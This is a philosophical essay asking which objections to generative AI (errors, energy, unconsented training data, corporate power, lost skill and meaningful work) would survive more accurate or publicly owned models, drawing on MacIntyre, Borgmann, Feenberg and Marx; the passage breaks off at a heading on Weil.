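# Would more accurate or non-corporate generative AI answer the objections to it?

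## The objections, and what it would mean to answer them

Generative AI, which includes chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request after training on very large collections of human work. Critics object that it gets facts wrong, that it uses too much electricity, that its makers took other people's work to build it, and that it puts people out of work while making a few companies very powerful. They also object that it does things people ought to do themselves. Some of these objections would no longer apply if the models were more accurate, or if someone other than a large company owned them. Whether the rest would still apply after both changes is a separate question from whether they are right.

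In *Why I'm against the use of generative AI altogether*, the novelist Andrea Bartz puts most of the blame on the technology's owners. She grants that it has helpful functions "in a vacuum" and writes that her issue is "with tech corporations, not individual users". Eleven of her 21 reasons for avoiding it concern how AI companies behave or how they built their products: defence contracts, political donations, pirated books, traumatised data labellers in Kenya. But her first four reasons could also apply to a chatbot run by a charity. She fears that chatbots weaken critical thinking, feed delusions and replace human company, and she regards putting one's name on machine-written prose as plagiarism.

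*The Deeper Problems with AI in Creative Work* argues that even if AI gets better at writing stories, "fundamental problems would remain that no algorithm refinement can fix". It lists the energy that models use, training on writers' work without permission or payment, the power of wealthy technology companies, and the treatment of creative labour as one more process to optimise. Better stories would indeed solve none of these problems, but most of them depend on how companies now build and own AI. A public library could in principle run an efficient model on clean power and train it only on books whose authors had agreed. Energy is also a poor example of something algorithms can't fix, since engineers cut a model's energy use partly by refining its algorithms. Only the objection about creative labour looks likely to remain under a different owner, and even that is partly about pay.

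An objector's own account of what is wrong with generative AI doesn't settle which objections would remain if the technology or its owners changed. Bartz blames the companies but also raises several objections that new owners would not answer. An essay about problems that technical fixes can't solve mostly lists problems that a different builder could fix.

### What "better" and "non-corporate" mean

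A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) separates hallucinations that contradict a checkable source from those that fabricate facts found in no source. Hallucinations have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), so it is reasonable to suppose an accurate model. We will generously assume one that states nothing false, does work as good as a competent person's, and declines to answer when it does not know.

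Ownership is less clear-cut. In the plain corporate case, a company trains a model, keeps the parameters (the numbers set in training that determine the output) on its own machines, and sells access. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that users can modify such a model without restriction, which is true technically but not always legally. For instance, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that Meta's licence for its Llama models contains restrictive terms and lets the company revoke it.

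An open-weight model may therefore still be a company's product, and the popular ones usually are. Tan and colleagues compared monthly downloads in late May 2025 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had about 6 million, compared with 900,000 for Pythia, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, and 29,000 for OLMo 2-7B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Someone who runs Llama at home keeps their messages off Meta's servers but still uses a model trained on data Meta chose.

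Non-corporate development means that a public, cooperative, community or non-profit body builds or runs the model. Open Future's *White Paper on Public AI* (2025) defines the public version by transparent governance, public accountability, equitable access to data and models, and a focus on public purposes. In a cooperative, the members jointly own the model and vote on its use. Legal form alone guarantees little. Bartz points out that OpenAI began as a non-profit.

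### The test

The ground of an objection is the fact that makes the thing objectionable to the critic. To test whether a change would answer the objection, we suppose that change, keep everything else the same, and ask whether the ground is gone, weaker, untouched or stronger. If the ground is still there, we call the objection a persistent objection relative to that change.

The assumption that nothing else changes matters most when considering a change of ownership. A city council that took over a chatbot would also take on its existing training data and electricity bill. New owners could change both, but they might not.

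Bowman (2026), in *Against Vibes Part 2*, asks much the same question about several common complaints, including whether models would become ethical if they used energy more efficiently, and whether it would be ethical to use models that produced less "slop", or low-quality machine output. He concludes that neither the energy complaint nor the slop complaint gives a categorical reason against using a model. The only argument he accepts is that the AI industry is gathering power at other people's expense, which he treats as an objection to the industry rather than the technology. Asking whether a better model would answer an objection is a useful way to find out what the objection rests on, but a bad way to rank objections by importance, because an objection that improvements would answer can still be a good reason not to use current models.

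Philosophers of war have used a similar test on weapons that choose their own targets. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins set aside technical concerns that would "lose their force" as AI improved, such as a weapon's failure to tell soldiers from civilians. They keep the objections that would count against a weapon even if it achieved the best possible results. Some objections are hard to sort this way. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected that nobody could justly be held responsible for a machine's war crimes, which sounds like an objection of principle. But two of the three had replied that it loses its force against a weapon that never makes mistakes, because such a weapon would commit no crimes. Sparrow also argued that a machine cannot stand in a relation of respect to the person it targets. Perfect accuracy would not answer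 that objection, though a machine that was a full moral agent might.

The same difficulty affects the boldest claim that an objection to generative AI is permanent. In *Losing Our Voice?*, Robbins and Blundell (2026) argue that a model has no desires, emotions or views, so its output cannot be communication or art however good it gets. They call this a conceptual issue that "won't ever go away". Neither greater accuracy nor a new owner would answer this objection, but it rests on two premises that a critic could reject. The first is that art passes on what the artist felt, a view they take from Tolstoy. They acknowledge the rival view that a work can be art because of what its audience finds in it. The second premise is that no future machine will have anything to express.

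Some objections, then, depend on how AI is built, and others apply to any machine that does the task. The table below has a separate column for this distinction because greater accuracy and non-corporate ownership aren't the only possible fixes. The objection to energy use, for example, could remain even if AI were perfectly accurate and publicly owned, but better chips and cleaner power could still answer it. The entries are first guesses based on the logic of each objection, and evidence could overturn any of them.

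| Objection | Its ground | If the model stopped making errors | If a non-corporate body owned it | Does it hold for any machine doing the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | People rely on false or poor output | Gone | Untouched | No |
| Unconsented training data | Makers used people's work without permission or pay | Untouched | Untouched, until the new owners license the work | No |
| Energy use | Training and running models causes emissions and takes water | Untouched, or stronger if accuracy needs more computing | Untouched, until the new owners build differently | No |
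| Concentrated power | A few companies control tools that many people need | Stronger | Gone, or weaker if the new owners still rent those companies' computers | No |
| Lost income | Clients buy machine output in place of paid work | Stronger | Weaker, if displaced workers share the proceeds | Only where they get no share |
| Lost skill | People stop practising what the machine does for them | Stronger | Untouched | Largely, unless the design keeps them practising |
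| Dehumanised work | Workers tend and correct output and no longer make things | Unclear: less correcting, but less left to do | Weaker, if workers decide how to use the machine | Disputed |
| Replaced human activity | A machine does what people ought to do themselves or with each other | Untouched or stronger | Untouched | Yes |

The most surprising entries are probably those where accuracy makes matters worse. Robbins and Blundell give the clearest argument for one of them. They expect people to value human expression less once nobody can tell it from imitation, just as perfect fakes of luxury goods lower the price of the originals. On this account, the loss grows as models improve. Robbins and Blundell also consider whether human work might instead gain value, as home-made biscuits did in the age of factory baking, but reply that a model can learn to imitate its flaws too. That reply seems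 right when the audience doesn't know who made the work, but it is weaker when they can watch the maker at work.

Lost skill may follow the same pattern. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) relays early findings that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking and encourages automation bias, the habit of trusting a system's results without enough scrutiny. A model that is nearly always right gives people even less reason to check. Its unchecked answers would do less damage on average, so a critic who cares only about good decisions might accept the loss of skill, but one who wants people to be able to think for themselves would still object to it.

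"Dehumanised" covers several complaints with different answers. Bender (2026), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, counts ghost work, the hidden and badly paid labour of preparing data, as a form of dehumanisation. An employer could end that with decent wages and conditions. *Generative AI and Creative Work* (2025) describes a problem that is harder to remove, in which automation separates an idea from its execution, minimises the time execution takes, and so removes the skills it used to require. The Irish columnist Patrick Freyne, in *16 reasons I hate AI*, predicts "less engaged, less skilled and more alienated work" in an unequal and deregulated economy, so he might expect something else under other owners. He also complains that people who stop making songs and stories miss the satisfaction of striving, and he doesn't limit that complaint to such an economy.

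People who object to AI sometimes make this distinction themselves. In *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 users, developers, moderators and administrators of Mastodon and Bluesky, two social networks that spread control among many parties. One interviewee said that lower energy consumption, or a fair system of consent and payment for training data, could change some of their opinions. Another imagined an "AI cooperative" whose members would pool their computers. A third said the point of social media was "people talking to each other", and accepted help from AI only while that stayed true. The interviews show that some objectors hold each kind of objection, but not how common each kind is, because the interviewees were volunteers from networks that attract people wary of corporate control.

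The objection that AI replaces human activity has the strongest case for persisting even if AI were more accurate or non-corporate. Sage Cammers-Goodwin and Rosalie Waelen argued in The Nation in March 2024 that efforts to regulate and improve AI draw attention away from this objection, because they take for granted that machines should do the imagining. But much depends on the activity. Robbins and Blundell picture someone who sends their mother to apologise to their partner because she is better at apologies. Her eloquence doesn't help, since the apology has to come from the person who owes it. Few people feel the same about correcting spelling, and some of the interviewees who disliked generated posts welcomed machine translation, which lets people take part who otherwise could not.

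### A subtitle translator

Translation is a good test case because reasonable people disagree about whether anything is lost. Suppose Ines writes English subtitles for Portuguese films, and the streaming company she works for replaces her with a model that makes mistakes. It translates a sarcastic "wonderful" as sincere praise, and once it adds a line that no actor spoke. Viewers complain, and the company hires Ines back at half her old rate to correct the output. She minds the mistakes as much as the viewers do, but she has other complaints. The model was trained on thousands of subtitles, including hers, and nobody asked her. Her income has halved, and she now spends her days correcting sentences she would never have written.

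Next, suppose the model stops making errors. The viewers no longer have a complaint, but Ines loses the dull work of correction and, with it, the other half of her income. She still objects to how the training data was obtained, probably more strongly now that the model competes with her on equal terms. After a year without practice, she is also slower at finding an English pun to match a Portuguese one.

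Now suppose that Ines belongs to a translators' cooperative that owns this error-free model. The members share the fees and vote on which jobs to accept, so the objection about concentrated power is gone and the one about income is weaker, though cheap subtitles may bring in less money to share. The consent problem is also gone if the members trained the model from scratch on work they chose to contribute, but not if they started from a company's open-weight model, because that model was trained on whatever text the company had scraped.

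Ines has some money and a vote, and she no longer translates. If she only wanted fair pay, the cooperative has largely answered her objection. But she may think that getting a joke across in two short lines, before the actor speaks again, was worth doing in itself. Alasdair MacIntyre's account of practices supports that view. In that case, neither greater accuracy nor cooperative ownership has answered her objection. Following Marx's account of alienation, she might also ask whether owning the machine has given her back the work.

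The cooperative could also vote that members write the subtitles and the model checks only their timing and spelling. Someone who thinks these objections are about design would say that Ines was objecting to one way of dividing the work, and that a better tool has answered her. Ines could reply that the arrangement satisfies her because the machine isn't doing the translating, which is what she wanted all along. They agree on the facts about the office but disagree about whether keeping the central task for people improves the technology or limits its use. A defender of the design view must also show that people keep their skill when they can get a finished translation with one click.

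## The argument that doing the work has value of its own

Ines could say that getting a joke across in two short lines was worth doing, whoever owned the machine that now does it. The general argument behind her complaint is older than chatbots and has three premises:

1. Some activities have value that does not lie in their output.
2. A machine that supplies the output removes the activity, or removes people's reasons to do it.
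3. Making the machine more accurate, or giving it a new owner, changes neither of these facts.

If all three are true, people lose something of value even when an accurate, publicly owned machine does the work. But the loss may be small. Washing machines ended a skilled household routine that hardly anyone wants back. So the argument can support a lasting objection to generative AI without showing that anyone should give it up.

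Critics dispute different premises of this argument. Those who think only results matter deny premise 1, while those who think most paid work has no value beyond its results can accept premise 1 but say it rarely applies. Premise 2 attracts the most replies, partly because it contains two claims. An employer who replaces Ines takes the activity away from her, whereas a novelist with a chatbot can still write every word herself but may wonder why she should. Defenders of better design reply that a machine need not take over the whole task, and others cite the survival of chess to argue that the reasons to take part survive too. Premise 3 seems the hardest to dispute, but ownership does affect who can take an activity away, because workers who own a machine can decide not to use it.

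### Goods that come only from taking part

The best-known support for premise 1 comes from Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981). MacIntyre calls an activity a practice if it is complex, cooperative and socially established, and has its own standards of excellence. People who try to meet those standards gain goods that belong to the activity, and over time they extend both their own abilities and the shared idea of what the activity is for. MacIntyre counts chess, farming and architecture as practices, but not planting turnips or laying bricks.

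Internal goods are those that belong to the activity itself. *Missing the point?*, a 2026 post on a University of Edinburgh blog, gives the example of the tactical awareness and strategic imagination that people develop by playing chess. External goods, such as money, status and power, can be gained in many other ways. MacIntyre illustrates the difference with a bright seven-year-old who wants sweets but has no wish to learn chess. If an adult gives the child sweets for playing, and more for winning, the child has every reason to cheat. If the child later comes to care about the kind of analysis and competition that chess offers, cheating would spoil what the child is playing for.

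If the child uses a chess engine, a stronger engine wins more sweets and a free one from a charity wins them more cheaply, but neither gives the child any of the internal goods, because the child isn't playing. *Missing the point?* similarly argues that students who use generative AI uncritically may get the degree but miss the disciplined inquiry and the growth in judgement.

For MacIntyre, though, the internal goods of portrait painting include excellent portraits as well as the painter's way of life. If a machine could make excellent portraits, the public would still have them to look at, and of these two goods only the way of life would still require human painters. A critic of the machine therefore has to rely more heavily on the value of that way of life than MacIntyre does.

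MacIntyre also separates practices from the institutions that house them, such as hospitals and universities. Institutions have to raise money and compete for standing, and he thinks their acquisitiveness threatens the practices they support. Giarmoleo, Pablo and colleagues (2026), in *Virtuous Organizations in the Age of AI*, apply this to nursing, whose internal goods include the helping relationship with a patient. They relay worries that a care robot may draw a nurse's attention from the patient to the machine, and that carers may lose skills such as helping someone to manage pain. They don't ask hospitals to refuse robots, because they also see robots relieving carers of exhausting work. A public hospital is still an institution with a budget, so on MacIntyre's account public ownership might ease the pressure on nurses but couldn't remove it.

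None of this gives an outsider a reason to value internal goods above cheaper or faster output. Bernacchio and Sinnicks (2025), in *Practice, Reason, and the Good*, raise the problem with the example of old-fashioned banking, which one scholar regards as a practice that strayed from its purpose under market pressure. The loss may be obvious to a traditional banker, but an outsider can reply that efficient banks and economic growth are worth more. Bernacchio and Sinnicks look for an answer in MacIntyre's later work, where he argues that by accepting a practice's standards, which they did not invent, people learn to ask whether the things they want are worth wanting. An aspiring basketball player who watches videos of Steph Curry may discover that the shot he prefers isn't a good one. A wrestler who has to make weight learns that his taste for fast food must change.

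That is a better reason for an outsider to care, but it supports a weaker conclusion than many critics of AI would like. It suggests that people need to take part in some practices, but doesn't show that translation has to be one of them. Ines could presumably learn to judge her desires by playing the cello instead.

### The hearth and the thermostat

The German-born American philosopher Albert Borgmann explained why a better machine might make the loss worse. In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), he compared the hearth with central heating. A hearth gave warmth, but somebody had to chop and carry the wood and tend the fire, and the household gathered around it. Borgmann calls the hearth a focal thing. In a passage that appears in Humanum Review's *the difference between things and devices*, he writes that such a thing "necessarily provides more than one commodity".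 Central heating provides only warmth. He calls it a device, meaning that it delivers a commodity, hides how it does so, and requires little skill or effort from the user.

As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)* explains, a device is marked by availability, which means that people can get what it supplies easily, safely, efficiently and almost anywhere. When engineers improve a device, they make what it supplies more available and leave the user less to do. A chatbot that invents sources is a poor device because a careful user still has to look things up. With an accurate one, the user only has to make the request. On Borgmann's view, accuracy would therefore strengthen the objection, because a chatbot that people can rely on will displace more of the reading and writing they would otherwise have done. The errors have no value of their own, and searching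 for an invented source is not much like the work the objection values.

Borgmann's distinction between economic and moral commodification also bears on who owns the AI. Economic commodification puts something on the market, while moral commodification cuts it off from the people, place and work it came from. Vegetables at a farmers' market are for sale but keep their connection with the community that grew them, whereas a McDonald's burger is a commodity in both senses. An essay from a free chatbot run by a public library would be a commodity only in the moral sense, because it wouldn't be for sale but the user would still get it without the work of writing it.

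Borgmann didn't want to abolish devices, and he thought technology had done most good when it was removing burdens such as hunger and disease. He regarded cholera as a bad burden and cooking for friends as a good one, so someone has to decide which kind a given piece of writing is. His critics say he romanticised the past, since keeping a fire going was often drudgery that people did to survive. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology, argues that Borgmann's idea of engagement conflates effort with meaning. Devices reduce effort, but a CD player also brings music to more people, who may listen with complete attention. If Verbeek is right, premise 2 needs a separate argument for each activity, because it doesn't follow from the amount of effort a machine saves.

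### Three ways that making a text can matter

Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, supply much of the detail that Borgmann left out. They call it decoupling when someone uses a machine to produce a text without the human activity that used to give the text part of its value.

Their opening example involves an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature from a template, rather than AI. In 2022, fans who had paid $599 for "hand-signed" copies of Bob Dylan's *The Philosophy of Modern Song* compared photographs online and found that their signatures were identical. Dylan had used an autopen. The publisher offered refunds and Dylan apologised. The autopen signatures were, if anything, more faithful to his handwriting than ones rushed at a signing table would have been, so a more accurate machine would not have satisfied the fans, and neither would one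 with a different owner.

The fans had paid for something they didn't get, so the case alone doesn't show that the act of signing mattered to them apart from the deception. A second case comes closer. In 2023 Vanderbilt University's Peabody College sent a condolence email after a shooting at Michigan State University. Students were upset that ChatGPT had helped to write it, even though a note in the email disclosed this.

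Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour explain such reactions by distinguishing three functions that producing a text can serve. The evidentiary function is to show something about the writer. A professor can infer from a carefully tailored email that a prospective student is serious, because a student with no real interest would rarely take the trouble. Once AI makes these emails easy to write, interested and uninterested students can send much the same thing.

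Writing serves a formative function when it develops the writer's abilities or makes the writer think. Teachers set essays because students learn by building and revising an argument, and a judge who must give written reasons may deliberate more carefully.

In its constitutive function, the process is part of what the text is, or of the standing it has. A will or a guilty plea has legal force only if it was made through the right procedure, so a document with exactly the same words that was not made that way has none. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour also draw on the philosopher Gwen Bradford, who defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently culminates in a product, and counts both as parts of it. If two books are equally good, the one that was harder to write is the greater achievement. By this definition, a better model tends to make its user's achievement smaller because it leaves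 less difficulty to overcome.

Different people bear these losses, and at different times. Teachers, employers and editors feel the evidentiary loss at once, because they must keep making decisions about texts that now provide little evidence. This is true even of texts written unaided, since they can't be sure which those are. The formative loss falls mainly on writers, especially beginners, and may take years to show. It can then spread through a profession, for instance when scholars who never developed their own judgement have to review each other's papers. Constitutive losses can fall on recipients, who may find out late or never, and on the person whose part the machine has taken. For example, a citizen has no say in a proposed regulation if a model comments in their place, even if it predicts exactly what they would have said.

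Accuracy restores none of these functions by itself, and a new owner helps only indirectly:

| Function | More accurate model | New owner | Different design or rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidentiary | No; with fewer slips, machine text is harder to spot | No | Often, through interviews, oral exams or records of drafting |
| Formative | Not by itself, though an accurate tutor teaches better | Only if the owner builds for learning and not for quick answers | Possibly, if people still do the hard part |
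| Constitutive | No | Rarely | Only by leaving the essential act to a person, or by changing what counts as essential |

A constitutive objection can survive every improvement in a machine and then disappear when people change a convention. In 2011 President Obama, who was abroad, authorised an autopen to sign legislation. The White House relied on a 2005 legal opinion that a president must make the decision to sign but may delegate the inscription. The autopen was no better than before, but lawyers had settled which part of signing had to be the president's own. A similar change in convention would have done little for Dylan's fans, who already had a signature that Dylan had authorised.

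### Why one repair can leave the other losses in place

Before AI, people could rely on the same text without agreeing why it mattered. US courts, for example, require government agencies to justify their regulations in detail. One theory is that drafting the justification forces officials to deliberate. Another is that a thorough record takes a lot of work, so an agency that produces one must care about the policy. Nobody had to choose between these theories while every thorough record took that work. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour call it second-order decoupling when a machine produces the record without the work and the two purposes separate.

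In a similar case in 2017, before chatbots, millions of automated comments flooded a Federal Communications Commission consultation on net neutrality. If comments matter only for the arguments they contain, the flood was mostly a logistical nuisance. But a comment may also matter because it shows that a citizen cared enough to write, and the automated ones were worthless as evidence of that.

An institution can restore one function of student work without restoring the others. An oral exam shows what a student understands but doesn't require the student to construct and revise a long argument. A Socratic chatbot, which asks questions and holds back answers, may help the student learn without showing the teacher what the student can do alone. The mathematician Daniel Litt has proposed awarding PhDs mainly for expertise that candidates demonstrate, even when AI produced their results. That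 would keep the training and the evidence of expertise, but it would abandon, or at least redefine, the idea that the thesis is the candidate's own achievement.

Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour expect institutions to repair the loss of evidence before the loss of learning. An employer who can't trust cover letters needs a substitute now, whereas trainee doctors who are slowly failing to learn have no deadline and little power. A trainee who writes a clinical note has to pull scattered information together and commit to an assessment, but hospitals are adopting AI scribes because they see notes as paperwork. Similarly, journal editors who can't find out how much of a paper a model wrote may decide that they don't need to know, as long as the paper is good.

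This forecast rests on a handful of early examples: employers are giving less weight to cover letters, colleges are returning to oral exams, and one newsroom has begun to accept pitches only by phone. These changes restore evidence, but they don't give anybody more practice at writing.

### If only the result matters

Someone who denies premise 1 will say that these institutions are right to judge the output. Mathematics ought to be their best example, since a proof is valid whoever or whatever found it. It is also the field where accuracy is easiest to secure, because computers can check a proof line by line. Yet more than two dozen Fields Medal winners signed a statement of concern after the announcement of a claimed AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions with million-dollar prizes. As Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour report, the signatories called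 solving problems only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. They asked whether a growing supply of solutions would sustain the training and exchange that the search for solutions used to support.

The prize-winning mathematicians' objection does not depend on AI making mistakes, so it is good evidence that even in mathematics, the value of doing the work can be separate from the accuracy of the result. It is less decisive against someone who values only output, because understanding is also a result, and a model that explained its proofs well might help supply it. The mathematicians also have personal reasons to value work they excel at. Still, a reader has to do some mathematics to understand an explanation, so counting understanding as an output still requires people to do part of the work.

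Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, considers the reply that an ethical argument's soundness doesn't depend on how its author arrived at it, so readers should just evaluate the output. Loi grants that this follows if ethics is a search for truths, but points out that philosophers have never agreed that it is. For a tradition running from Socrates to Kierkegaard and Nietzsche, the inquirer's own engagement is part of the inquiry.

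Loi compares the rule that philosophers should do their own thinking with the rules of sport. Someone who covers the course on roller skates hasn't run a marathon, because the ban on wheels is part of what a marathon is, whereas football's ninety-minute length is arbitrary. Most rules fall somewhere in between, and perhaps this one does too. Loi proposes that authors publish a record of how they and the model produced the work, and does so in a paper for which models drafted passages under Loi's direction. Such a record restores evidence of how the work was done, but it leaves open whether directing a model counts as doing philosophy.

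### Feenberg's reply and Borgmann's answer

Defenders of better design can accept premise 1 and dispute premise 2. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg accuses Borgmann of mistaking the way particular societies have built technology for its essence. His main example is the computer network. Engineers designed the French Teletel system and the Internet to distribute data, but users took them over for conversation, and people were soon using Teletel to look for partners. Designers then built in support for conversation.

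Borgmann complained that people who meet through such networks become disposable to one another, like water from a tap. Feenberg grants that there is a good deal of truth in this, but thinks Borgmann compares the best face-to-face conversations with the worst online ones. In 1995 Feenberg studied an online group for people with ALS, an incurable disease that gradually paralyses them. About 500 patients and carers read the exchanges, and a few dozen took an active part. They wrote frankly about dying and sex, which may have been easier because they had no other connection with each other. They also drew up a list of priorities and presented it to the national ALS society.

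In *Response to My Readers*, Borgmann (2002) answered two other critics, Verbeek and Hans Achterhuis, but he also discussed Feenberg's work and conceded a lot. He praised Feenberg's account of how citizens adapt technology to their own ends, and he agreed that some devices support engagement, as in alpine skiing and bicycle racing. He argued that skis mediate the engagement rather than procure it, because the skier still has to deal with the slope and the snow.

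Borgmann also denied that a few good cases show how people typically use a device. He imagined an American who answers a complaint about the country's meagre foreign aid by describing three acquaintances who give generously to Oxfam. The description is true, but it doesn't refute the complaint. Borgmann noted that Feenberg himself allowed that creative adaptations of technology might be "few and far between".

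Feenberg's examples refute the claim that devices displace engagement by their nature, but Borgmann didn't defend that claim. Their remaining disagreement is largely an empirical one about typical use. Generative AI is a harder case for Feenberg's side, because Teletel's users added conversation to a network meant for data, whereas a writer adapting a text generator has to find a use for it other than generating the text, such as asking it to criticise a draft. Many people use it this way, but they can always get the finished text with one more request, and only trials can show how often learners and workers refrain from asking for it.

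Feenberg's view also gives people a reason to care who controls design, a question the critic Evgeny Morozov has taken up in the debate over AI's ownership. Borgmann was less hopeful about that too, suggesting in a 2006 essay on Feenberg that people with democratic control over technology might want undemocratic technologies. A cooperative could therefore still choose a device, such as a thermostat, that does the work for its members.

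### Ropes, helicopters and cameras

People have always adopted new tools within existing practices. The philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, pointed out in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that a mountaineer with ropes is still climbing, while someone who reaches the summit by helicopter is not. Photography seems to have let people who wanted a likeness skip the painting, as a helicopter skips the climb, but it also created new challenges for others. It took over much of the demand for painted portraits, while photographers developed their own standards of excellence and painters turned to things that cameras couldn't do. So premise 2 may be true of one activity while a new activity develops beside it.

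Prompting a model could become a practice in the same way. Better models may undermine it, though, because a skilled prompter has little left to excel at if a careless request yields an excellent picture. Enough skill may still remain, as it did when cameras became automatic and photographers still had to choose the subject and the moment. Even then, a new practice doesn't compensate people who wanted to keep the old one, such as a portrait painter who has no wish to take photographs.

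A proposed distinction between "tool AI" and "substitutive AI" would let a school or an office apply the difference between ropes and helicopters. AI is a tool when it handles determinate standards, which work either meets or fails, such as correct spelling. It is a substitute when it handles indeterminate standards, which people can meet in countless ways, such as a persuasive argument or a beautiful melody. The reasoning is that only indeterminate standards call for judgement, and that using judgement is what gives the activity meaning. Editing a machine's first draft does not restore that meaning, because the draft already contains the main choices. One check is to hide the finished work and ask its supposed maker to explain the choices in it.

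An advantage of this line is that it doesn't move when a model becomes more accurate or changes owners. But it rests on the doubtful claim that work with settled standards needs no judgement. A proof is either valid or invalid, but finding one can take years of deciding what to try. A tumour may be either malignant or benign, but the pathologist may have to decide which from an ambiguous slide. An engineer's load calculation has a right answer only after the engineer has decided which loads to include. If validity were the only test, a model that proves theorems would count as a tool like a spellchecker, yet that use is what worries the Fields Medallists.

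The rule about first drafts is also too strict. Translators always start from somebody else's text, and Ines made plenty of choices. Hiding the finished work and asking the person about it is a more useful check, since a student who had only pasted an essay question into a model would have nothing to say. But this mainly tests memory, so someone who had supervised a model closely might pass, while a pianist who had just improvised for an hour might fail.

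Suits's example suggests asking which difficulty the activity is for. A spellchecker leaves the main difficulty of writing a novel in place, as a rope does for a climber, but for a child learning to spell it removes the difficulty, as a helicopter would. The same software can therefore preserve an activity for one user and remove it for another, so the line has to be drawn between uses rather than products.

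### Jobs that are not practices, and practices that nobody pays for

MacIntyre's own examples limit the argument's scope. If planting turnips isn't a practice, typing figures from one form into another surely isn't, and his account gives no reason to keep a person doing it. People disagree about how many jobs do qualify. Bernacchio and Sinnicks list researchers who have argued that accounting, banking, pharmaceutical manufacturing and even management do. Other critics deny that anyone is morally entitled to work of this kind, since workers want very different things from their jobs.

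This reply narrows the objection considerably, but it is hard to apply to individual tasks. Planting is an essential part of farming, and writing clinical notes can help junior doctors learn to reason, even though it looks like paperwork. Managers often decide which tasks are only a means to an end, and they save money by putting tasks in that category.

People can also keep doing themselves what machines do better. A computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but people still play, teach and watch chess. If internal goods come only from taking part, people who take part can still get them, however good the machines become. MacIntyre's account, which supports premise 1, therefore also provides a reply to premise 2.

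Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, found otherwise. In 2016 he lost four games out of five to AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, and he later retired. "I could no longer enjoy the game," he told the New York Times in 2024. He could still play, but he had lost a reason to, as we would expect if premise 2 is true. But he is one person, and an unusual one, because AlphaGo took away his chance of being the best player there was, which a club player never had. Better machines may do most harm to the motivation of people near the top, from whom everyone else learns.

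Chess is also a favourable example because its organisers can ban computers from tournaments and its audience wants to see people compete, so machines haven't taken the prize money. People who read subtitles, though, mostly want to follow the film. If a model lets them do so for less, Ines can still translate at home in the evenings, but without a fee, viewers or an editor to tell her when a joke doesn't work. MacIntyre's practices are cooperative, and beginners learn the standards from people who have spent years trying to meet them. If hardly anyone can earn a living from translation, beginners will have fewer such people to learn from. Audiences might pay extra for human work, and experiments with AI labels give some idea of how much they care whether a person did it.

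Part of this loss is financial, so premise 3 is too strong here. A public body could pay translators and fund apprenticeships, regardless of who built the model. Borgmann wanted governments to support playing fields and jazz festivals for similar reasons, though according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy he admitted that such remedies might look like "pretty weak tea" beside the world's larger problems. A grant could keep Ines translating and give her colleagues to argue with about puns, but viewers still wouldn't need her subtitles. If she valued her work partly because people who knew no Portuguese depended on her to laugh in the right place, she would still have lost that.

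## The argument that a change of owner is not enough

A public grant might keep Ines translating, and a cooperative would pay her a share of the model's earnings. Both remedies change who receives the money or owns the machine. Many socialists expected a change of ownership to cure degrading factory work, because workers would no longer be appendages of machines that belonged to capitalists. Others on the left doubted it, and so did a pope who had lived under communism. If the doubters were right about looms and milling machines, the objection that AI dehumanises work may well still apply without corporate ownership. The cause would be the way people divide up the work, which a new owner could change but might not.

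### Marx on work that belongs to someone else

Karl Marx argues in *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844* that wage labour separates workers from their product, their activity, their human capacities and other people. The product belongs to the employer, who grows more powerful as the workers make more of it. Ines is an unusually literal example, because her old subtitles helped to train the model that replaced her.

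The activity doesn't belong to the workers either. They do it to satisfy needs that have nothing to do with the work, and Marx writes that the worker "feels at home when he is not working". He adds that bees and beavers build only what they or their young immediately need, whereas people can make things when they need nothing, and can do so "in accordance with the laws of beauty". Wage labour turns that capacity into a way of staying alive. Workers who experience their own activity as forced also come to see other people as masters or as fellow instruments.

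A cooperative that owned its subtitles would answer the complaint about the product, but not automatically the one about the activity. Marx scorned remedies that left the activity unchanged. He writes that higher wages would be "nothing but better payment for the slave", and that if everyone earned the same wage, society itself would become "an abstract capitalist". He also held that private property begins as a consequence of alienated labour, although each later reinforces the other. Transferring ownership alone would therefore change a consequence of alienated labour without changing the labour itself.

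In *Capital* (1867), Marx put more weight on who employs the machinery. He wrote that a craftsman uses a tool, but in the factory the machine uses the worker, who has to follow its movements. He didn't think machines must always have this effect. He compared two descriptions of an automatic factory by Andrew Ure, a Scottish enthusiast for industry. In the first, the combined workers are in charge of the machinery, and in the second they are organs attached to it. Marx thought the first could fit any large-scale use of machines, while the second described how capital used them. He accordingly treated the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, as having picked the wrong target. He wrote that workers needed time and experience to learn to distinguish machinery from capital's use of it.

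On this view, a critic who blames AI for spoiling Ines's job repeats the Luddites' mistake, and a change of ownership addresses the cause of the problem. The change would have to be deep, since payments from the cooperative would not have satisfied the Marx of 1844. One of his own observations also fits badly with the idea that ownership is the cause. He noticed that workers must adapt to the uniform motion of the machines, and thought this produced a barracks-like discipline. A loom runs at the same speed when a weavers' collective owns it. The weavers could slow it down, but they would then have less cloth to sell than their competitors.

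### Weil on those who direct and those who carry out

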